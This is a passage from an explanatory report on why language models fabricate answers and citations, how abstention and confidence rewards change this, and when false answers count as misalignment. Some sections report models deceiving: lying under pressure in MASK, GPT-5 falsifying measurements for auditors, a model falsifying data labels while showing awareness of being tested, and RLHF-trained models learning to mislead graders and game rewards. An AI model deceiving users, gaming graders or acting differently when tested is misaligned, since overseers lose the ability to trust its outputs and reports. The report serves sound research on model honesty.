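Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following alone could explain the rise seen in post-trained models. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks. If the user asks for two sources and the model can't check whether a source exists, it will invent some, even if no reward favoured invented sources over honest refusals. The prompt that asks for several paragraphs tests whether length explains the effect, but it can't distinguish instruction-following from a learned habit of bluffing.

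Another experiment shows that a careless grader would reward the behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without any information about which sources were real. It scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so its scores depended mostly on the number of sources. This makes it plausible that human or automated graders have rewarded fabrication, but doesn't show that they did.

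The prompt to express uncertainty rather than guess cut fabrication across the twelve models from 29% to 8% on obscure works and from 55% to 14% on nonexistent ones. It also lowered the share of answers that cited sources without inventing any, from roughly 34% to 21%. The models' data and memory stayed the same, so a different answering policy could have prevented many of the fabrications. But the test changed a prompt instruction, not the training reward, so it doesn't directly show how changing the reward would affect fabrication.

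### Giving abstention its own reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above those answers' average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose one attempt at a question gives a false answer and another says "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both attempts score −1 and training favours neither. A three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the two attempts' average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. But if most attempts at the question are right, the average is above 0 and the model becomes less likely to abstain.

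Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. They did this with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table gives average shares of questions.

| Model and setting | Two-way reward: correct | Two-way reward: wrong | Three-way reward: correct | Three-way reward: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
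| Qwen, no documents | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

This is close to a direct test of incentive-driven error, because the models in each pair had the same starting weights and training questions and differed only in the reward. For Llama without documents, the three-way reward removed 42.8 points of wrong answers, about two thirds of the total, and lost 5.7 points of correct ones. Withholding answers at random would have lost about 25 points of correct answers for the same reduction in errors. With documents, where the models could answer more questions correctly, the reward removed only three to four wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

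Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. These are the results for Llama with documents on one of the question sets:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
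| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers, which fell by 20.1 points, while correct answers fell by 3.7 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. In theory, this second increase should remove answers given with between 50% and 75% confidence, which should include one to three correct answers for each wrong one. The observed ratio was 1.7. Most of the errors removed by the increase to 0 were due to the incentive, and removing the remaining errors meant losing more and more correct answers for each one removed.

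Training a model to imitate correct answers can also suppress abstention, as rewards can. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama this way, its rate of wrong answers when given no documents rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and it stopped abstaining altogether. They suggest that teaching a model to reproduce answers it doesn't know encourages it to go beyond its knowledge. Something similar may have happened in Naboulsi's models, where most of the rise in fabrication came from training on example conversations.

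### How reinforcement learning removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied problems for which the right response is always to abstain. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed to solve them. They then trained four open models on ordinary problems, with binary grading as the reward. Every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

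After this training, the models almost never refused unanswerable questions, though all four had refused more often before it. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows the two models that had some post-training before the experiment.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary training | Llama-3.1-8B: 10% unanswerable | Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B: 10% unanswerable |
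|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 0% | 79% | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 1% | 70% | 9% | 99% |
| Altered competition problems refused | 0% | 75% | 2% | 90% |
| Grade-school problems solved | 83% | 79% | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 problems solved | 43% | 40% | 72% | 72% |

The training problems were all mathematical, so the improvement on factual questions shows that learning to refuse carried over to another subject. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 1% of the altered competition problems and 4% of the unanswerable word problems after training.

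This experiment is weaker evidence about arbitrary facts than the one by Wei and colleagues. It changed the training questions as well as the reward. It also didn't penalise guessing on problems that have an answer, because a wrong answer and a refusal both still earned 0. The factual questions were ones nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model could learn to refuse them by recognising the kind of question, which wouldn't help it decide whether it knows a stranger's birthday.

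### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a model to abstain, a developer can have it answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward:

> reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

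Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24, or 0.36, whereas stating 100% gives 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. More generally, the model does best by stating the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty, unlike the squared one, lacks this property. Under it, an answer with an even chance of being right would score at most 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A badly designed reward for honesty about confidence could therefore encourage a model to choose false answers over plausible ones.

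The table compares the squared penalty with the ordinary reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary reward: accuracy | Ordinary reward: calibration error | Confidence reward: accuracy | Confidence reward: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 63.0% | 37 points | 62.1% | 3 points |
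| Six other question sets | 53.9% | 46 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The gain came mostly from the reward, not from the instruction to reason about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model with the ordinary reward, its calibration error on questions like those in training fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model with the confidence reward had an error of 9 points even without the instruction.

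With the confidence reward, the share of wrong answers on these questions rose slightly, from 37.0% to 37.9%. But the wrong answers were less misleading, because a reader can discount an answer that comes with 20% confidence. To turn stated confidence into abstentions, someone would have to choose a threshold below which the model doesn't answer. The ordinary model's confidence would have been useless for this, because it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only half the time, as it would be by chance. With the new reward, the figure was 69%, which is much better but still far from reliable.

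### Why a penalty can fail in training

The dominance argument and the threshold formulas describe the best policy for a given reward, but training doesn't always find that policy. *KARL* (2026) finds that a fixed three-way reward can drive a model to abstain on every question. Early in training, the model often produces groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions in these groups always score above average, even when the model could have learned the answer with more practice. As the model abstains more, it has fewer chances to find correct answers.

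A model that always abstains may be unable to learn to answer again. All its attempts at a question earn the same reward, so none is above or below average and training has nothing to reinforce. According to a later paper on abstention, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) attributes the collapse of such models to a vanishing training signal. If so, the problem would be hard to fix by adjusting only the size of the reward.

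One proposed remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining on each question according to how the model's attempts at it turn out. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this beat a fixed three-way reward on just over half of the test sets (17 of 31) without lowering accuracy.

He, He and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026) trained one model to follow any confidence threshold stated in the prompt, as the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues require. Wu and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of penalty, but their model behaved almost identically at every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a single model might lack the capacity to suit every attitude to risk.

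He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in how GRPO processes rewards. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 at a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 9 at a threshold of 90%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both thresholds produce the same training signal, +1 for each abstention and −1 for each wrong answer. The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

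They removed the division, which preserved the difference between penalties but let the largest ones dominate training. To control this, they gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds. By the end of training, a correct answer at a threshold of 90% scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored −0.9. The penalty was still nine times the reward, so the best policy stayed the same.

The resulting model was trained from Qwen3-4B. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Those averages imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, and that correct answers fell by nearly as much, from 55% to 41%. Accuracy at the 90% threshold was still 9 points below the target.

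In the experiments on stated penalties, frontier models hardly changed how often they abstained. The result from He and colleagues suggests that this is partly a failure of training, since even a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to respond to the penalties. But their result doesn't show that a model can learn to judge its own answers accurately enough to meet a high threshold.

### Better answers or better abstention

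A three-way reward might teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know, or only to use a signal it already had. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three open models with the reward from Wei and colleagues and compared them with the same models without that training. An external program withheld the lowest-confidence answers from the models without the training until both versions answered the same share of questions.

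The strongest measure of confidence was semantic entropy, which is high when repeated attempts at a question give answers with different meanings. When the program used this measure, the untrained model would have got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong. The figure was 84.3% for the models trained to abstain, and only 59.5% when the program used a cruder measure based on the probability of the answer's words.

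The training therefore didn't make the models better than a good external check at choosing when to abstain. They still made fewer errors at the same answer rate, because training had also improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and left abstention to an external program that read the models' internal activity. The error rate among the answers these models gave was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than for models trained on the three-way reward.

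This fits the evidence that there are usable signs of when a model lacks an answer, even before anyone trains it to abstain. Many errors occur because the model answers despite those signs, and a developer can change when it answers by changing the reward or using an external program. The program has the advantage that its threshold is easy to adjust. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose steadily as the reward for it increased, but Zhang and colleagues found that retraining with different rewards hardly changed how often their models answered.

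### What the scores of released models can show

These experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, outsiders mostly have to rely on test results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calculates a model's hallucination rate as

> hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

The denominator includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so the rate isn't the share of a model's answers that are wrong.

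A model that knows very little can have a very low hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. By the formula from Artificial Analysis, the first has a hallucination rate of about 0.05% and the second about 29%. Yet the second correctly answers 72% of all the questions, and the first only about 5%. The second model might be just as reliable as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

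A model can also have a lower hallucination rate than another while giving more wrong answers. A model that answers every question and gets 95% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. A model that gets 10% right, 9% wrong and abstains on the rest has a rate of 10%, although it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The published figures imply this breakdown for two of them:

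| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The two models differ by 9 points in correct answers and about 17 points in wrong ones. (The shares for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101% because of rounding.) Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score. It therefore can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

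The difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon cannot confidently be attributed to a reward for abstaining, even though it resembles the difference between the two-way and three-way rewards in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The models in that experiment began with the same weights, while Google and Anthropic train theirs on different data, with different methods and probably at different sizes. Claude Fable 5.1 may know more, guess more, or both. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, and nobody outside Google can tell how many of its unanswered questions Gemini 4 Carbon would have got right.

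Even a comparison of one company's models over time can mislead. The October 2026 version of the test left out questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell though the models themselves had not changed. A new model may also abstain less because it can answer more questions correctly, because its developer changed the reward, or because it spends longer reasoning before it answers. Only the developer could separate these explanations, because that would require training the same model with and without each change.

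## When a false answer counts as misalignment

Wei and colleagues removed about two thirds of a small model's wrong answers by changing its reward. An incentive had caused those errors, but that doesn't settle whether the model was misaligned. A student who guesses in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers is also responding to an incentive, and may be truthful elsewhere.

### A criterion from the Codex paper

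Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. In an appendix they consider an informal definition of alignment, on which a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Since it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, they looked for conditions that an experiment could check:

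> A model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, even though it can give A and can tell whether the user wants A or B.

A model counts as "capable" of a task if prompting, a little further training or direct changes to its internals can bring out the ability to do it, provided that ability is already in the model. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires doing the first.

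Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to bugs. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, so it was capable of writing better code. This gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers assumed that the model could learn to recognise such an instruction with a little training, and concluded that Codex was misaligned.

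Buggy examples in the prompt might also have left the model unable to write good code, which would be a lack of robustness rather than misalignment. Chen and colleagues thought this explained little, because Codex's training data contained plenty of similar bugs.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. According to a footnote, the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

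### Applying the criterion to "I don't know"

In the birthday test, output A is "I don't know" and output B is an invented date. The user prefers A to B, because the prompt asked for the date only if the model knew it. The model is capable of A, since any assistant can produce the words "I don't know". The last condition, that the model can tell when the user wants A, is the difficult one. The user wants A only when the model doesn't know the date, so the model meets this condition only if it can tell what it doesn't know.

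If the training text never mentioned a person's birthday, the model can often detect that it lacks the answer. Its repeated attempts tend to give different dates, as DeepSeek-V3's did, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sign of ignorance can be used even in models that weren't trained to abstain. Many invented answers therefore meet the criterion for misalignment. The exceptions include the falsehoods in Guo and Li's theorem, which the model can't distinguish from facts.

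False answers are harder to judge when the model is partly confident in them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence in each, gets 40 wrong, and can't tell which. If the user is content with answers that are right 60% of the time, none of these answers counts as misalignment under this criterion. If the user asked for answers only above 75% confidence, the model should have abstained on all 100. If it can tell 60% confidence from 75%, it disregarded the user's wishes each time it answered, so all 100 answers count as misalignment, including the 60 that are correct.

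The criterion seems too broad when applied to right answers, which the user would prefer even to an abstention. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under one prompt but gave the Arctic fox under another. It is therefore capable of the right answer, and it can presumably detect that someone asking a question wants one. Taken literally, the criterion counts this lapse of recall as misalignment. One could reply that the second prompt interfered with the model's recall, as buggy code might have interfered with Codex's ability to write correct code, but the criterion gives no rule for deciding when a prompt has done that.

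The clearest case of misalignment is a model that guesses despite a strong sign that it doesn't know the answer. A model meets every condition if it is only 7.5% confident but still answers a user who wanted only known facts. GPT-5-mini came close when it answered exam questions despite reporting doubts and being told that errors would be penalized. It may have lacked the habit of acting on its doubts, but this can probably be taught, since He and colleagues trained a much smaller model to follow stated thresholds.

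Most prompts don't mention guessing. If the user prefers a plausible guess to a refusal, a model that guesses is doing what the user wants, so even a wrong guess doesn't count as misalignment under this criterion.

### How much the word should cover

Some would call a rewarded guess misaligned whether or not the model can tell what it knows, because training gave it a different aim from the user's. Chen and colleagues reason this way about Codex. They think its training objective makes it better described as trying to continue a prompt in the style of its training text than as trying to help. They therefore expect it to continue confused code with more confused code, even if it is able to write better code. By the same reasoning, a model trained with binary grading is better described as trying to score points than as trying to inform. The two aims lead to different answers when the model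 is unsure, which is when the false answers occur.

This view explains why changing the reward removes so many errors, but it is broad. A base model is trained to predict text, not to serve a user, so every base model would count as misaligned, even one whose only fault is completing strangers' biographies with made-up dates.

A narrower definition of misalignment would include only false answers that the model knows are false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is meant to be believed, which excludes hallucinations. They are defining lying, not misalignment, but they give a reason to keep the two kinds of falsehood apart. They warn against "safetywashing", or presenting greater ability as greater safety. A model that learns more people's birthdays will invent fewer of them. If every invention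 counted as misalignment, the model would seem better aligned even though its aims hadn't changed.

It is hard to say what a model believes when it guesses. A calibrated model that answers "3 July" when asked for a stranger's birthday gives that date a 1 in 365 chance. In one sense it represents its answer as almost certainly false, but in another it has no belief about the date that the answer could contradict.

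OpenAI's definition of deception covers some of these cases. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, includes answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them as one type of deception. A guess would therefore be deceptive if the model wrote out its doubts in its reasoning but left them out of its answer, even if it had no idea of the right date.

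Others would treat a wrong guess as a failure of ability until someone shows that the model could have answered correctly. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) calls a system misaligned if it can do a task but "chooses not to", and not if it fails through incompetence. Naboulsi says the dominant view of fabricated citations rests on a similar assumption, that the model can't retrieve the reference and supplies the most plausible substitute.

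This default guards against reading motives into mistakes, and it suits a model that nobody has tested. It is less convincing for models in which researchers have found usable signs of ignorance. But those findings are mostly averages. Even if a predictor usually gives lower scores to questions the model will get wrong, the model may not have been able to recognise that it didn't know one particular birthday.

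### Lies under pressure

Researchers have looked for falsehoods that missing knowledge can't explain. The MASK benchmark, built by Ren and colleagues, measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something else. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true.

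The published lie rates for ten leading models of the time ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None of them was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many of the responses that weren't lies were evasive. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores agreed with human labels on 86% of the 150 examples checked.

Ignorance can't explain these falsehoods, but the models may have been following instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in MASK. One gives the model facts in private instructions and encourages it to tell the user something false. Another asks for misinformation. A model that writes the requested misinformation may deceive its eventual readers, but it does what its user asked, so the Codex criterion wouldn't count it as misaligned with that user. MASK therefore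 shows that it was easy to get models to contradict their beliefs, but it gives much less evidence that they lied to pursue their own aims.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match perfectly, and −1 means that they are reversed.) The researchers conclude that honesty depends more on design and fine-tuning than on ability. The scoring may account for part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact can't be counted as lying about it. Weaker models, which have fewer consistent beliefs, may therefore look more honest than they are.

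Newer tests give models longer tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid a regulatory violation, though it deceived less often than o3. In a test of falsified logs, its deception rate was 3.4% when the prompt stated a goal in weaker terms, and substantially higher when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. As in MASK, much of the model's motive to deceive came from its instructions.

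OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later test by Apollo Research, set in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Apollo Research cautions against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates, because in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested.

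### Questions about a missing image

OpenAI has a simpler test with no stated pressure to lie. It removes the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measures how often the model answers anyway. The prompt shows whether a chart is attached, so the model doesn't have to remember any facts, and the theorems about rare facts and limited memory don't apply.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that o3 gave deceptive responses to 87% of these questions and that GPT-5's reasoning version did so for 9%. That December, it published figures for two later models, separating prompts with a strict answer format from the rest.

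| Model | August test | December test, strict format | December test, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 89% | 54% |

The results from the two dates may not be comparable, so GPT-5.1 wasn't necessarily worse than GPT-5. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable, and GPT-5.2 did worse.

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 followed format instructions in some prompts, such as "Only output an integer", instead of reporting that the image was missing. The fabricated citations in Naboulsi's study may also have come from following instructions too literally. But strict format instructions can be only part of the explanation for GPT-5.2, because the rate also rose, from 34% to 54%, when the format was lenient.

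Someone who asks for an integer from a chart presumably doesn't want the model to make one up if no chart is attached. GPT-5's low rate shows that a model can learn to recognise that the chart is missing. A little training would probably have taught o3 the same, and if so, its answers were misaligned by the Codex criterion. It is less certain that they were knowing falsehoods, because o3 may have had the information that no image was attached but not used it when it produced an answer.

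### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

GPT-5's improvement followed training in which OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection that wasn't available. In other tasks, the search tool returned only errors, or the request referred to something that had been removed.

On tests of the same general kind, the deception rate fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5 in coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether models decline questions with no proper answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 44% for o3. The training seems to have improved the model's reporting of missing files and failed tools more than its ability to recognise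 unanswerable questions in general. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

Later OpenAI models have had mixed results. GPT-5.2 was deceptive on 26% of the impossible coding tasks, up from 18% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI considers some of these failures arguably benign, because the model tried to write a whole missing program from scratch instead of claiming success without trying. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

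Deception in ordinary use is harder to measure. OpenAI has a second model read the written reasoning behind each response and flag responses that misrepresent it. In a sample of real conversations, this method flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. It works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so if fewer responses from such models are flagged, that could be partly because their reasoning reveals less.

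### Learning to convince the grader

Training on human approval creates another incentive to give wrong answers, because people sometimes approve of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two open 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, with rewards set by a model of human judgements. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated the quick checks people tend to make.

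The researchers then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge each program. They compared how often people approved the model's wrong output before and after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong output approved before | Wrong output approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
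| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Rewarding the models for human approval barely improved their correctness. The reading model had fabricated evidence even before this training, but afterwards its fabrications were more convincing. The programming model now wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the tests people thought to try. When the models were rewarded for correctness instead, they misled people far less often and gave more right answers, so the reward for approval seemed to be at fault.

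These results would be good evidence that rewarded falsehoods reveal a different aim, but they are in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer account, they acknowledge that their counter-evidence "is not comprehensive". The size of the effect in ordinary training is therefore unknown.

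Even if the results hold, they don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. Naboulsi, who doesn't claim that fabricated citations are deception, points out that such a failure may mean only that the detector doesn't work on a different kind of model.

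Naboulsi also describes a later experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a large model on 80 tasks chosen because their scoring was easy to exploit. The model then misbehaved far outside those tasks, and in 27% of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. Yet on many standard alignment tests it looked as well aligned as before. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for exploiting a grader can change its behavior broadly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so.

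### Misconceptions copied from people

Common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, arise differently from invented birthdays. The training text contains plenty about the subject, but much of it is false. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer a question give the same wrong answer. A calibrated base model will give that answer about 70% of the time, whether it was trained on a thousand such passages or a million. An assistant that always picks the most probable answer will give it every time. Adding text in which a larger share of passages repeat the misconception will make the model worse.

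One additional accurate page might correct a false answer about a stranger's birthday by supplying the date, unlike a false answer that repeats a common misconception. Abstaining when uncertain also helps less with misconceptions, because a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a claim is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first scored worse, as Lin and colleagues had expected, because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that the trend later reversed with even larger models. Larger models may have become better at telling which claims come from reliable writers, and changes in post-training may also have helped.

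By MASK's definitions, a model that has learned a misconception and repeats it is inaccurate but honest, because its statement matches its belief. A model that has learned the correct account but repeats the misconception because the prompt sounds superstitious is more like Codex, which wrote buggy code after reading buggy code. Asking the same question in neutral terms can help distinguish the two cases. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier false answer didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

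## How to attribute a measured error rate to its causes

When a model gives false answers to 38% of the questions on a test, its developer has hundreds of errors to explain. No single experiment can separate errors caused by missing knowledge, failed recall and a habit of guessing, but several together can narrow the possibilities if the developer knows what each one changes and what it holds fixed.

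The error rate also has to be measured by the same standard throughout, which can be hard to ensure. In Moon's experiments, the main grader counted many vague replies as abstentions. A stricter grader that looked for explicit refusals found almost none in three of the four model families. Naboulsi's automated judge labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations it checked as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, though the mix of citations had hardly changed. A developer who tested one model before that shift and another after it could have found a difference that didn't exist.

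| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the fact | The information in the prompt | The model's parameters and the question |
| Try harder to elicit the fact | The wording, the sampling settings or the time to reason | The parameters and the information in the prompt |
| State the penalty for errors | The instructions about when to answer | The parameters and the question |
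| Compare base and post-trained versions | Everything that post-training teaches | The pretraining data and the model's size |
| Compare answers under other prompts | The pressure or context around the question | The parameters and the fact in question |

### Supplying the fact

If a wrong answer becomes right when the prompt includes the fact, the model could use the fact but didn't produce it unaided. The model may not have stored the fact, or may have failed to recall it. This test doesn't show which, or whether the model could have known to abstain.

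If the answer stays wrong, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In another test, models often chose wrongly when asked which of two similar scientists fitted a description, even though they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

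This test needs a control, because inserting any text can change what a model writes next. In an experiment reported in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing the first error in answers about obscure subjects halved the number of later errors, whether or not the replacement was true. A developer should therefore also try inserting a statement that doesn't contain the answer, and credit the fact only with the improvement beyond what that statement produces.

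### Trying harder to elicit it

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions up to 30 times and varied the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the knowledge as accessible. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors made by two open models involved accessible knowledge. In another 36%, the model was confidently wrong every time.

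Allowing the models to say "I don't know" cut the share of persistent confident errors from 36% to 4%. However, an error no longer counted as persistent and confident if the model expressed doubt under even one of the conditions, so the drop does not mean that the models abstained reliably.

A single right answer among many attempts may also be luck. If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer is 40% in ten attempts and 79% in thirty. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the median success rate across 30 rewordings was 17% for one model and 13% for the other, so some of the "accessible" knowledge may have been lucky guesses.

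*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a stricter test for stored facts, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures to facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall. The study is one of the most direct published attempts to divide errors by cause, but it doesn't measure how many errors a better answering policy would prevent.

If every attempt to get the correct answer fails, the model may lack the fact, or the developer may not have found the right prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of persistent errors as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Even methods that added outside information corrected only about 20% of these errors, possibly because the added text often lacked the fact the model needed.

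### Stating the penalty

If telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized makes it withhold many wrong answers and few right ones, it had usable signs that those answers were likely to be wrong and was guessing anyway. If its answers don't change, it may lack such signs or be ignoring the instruction. Wang and colleagues found that models hardly changed their behaviour even when the prompt told them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer.

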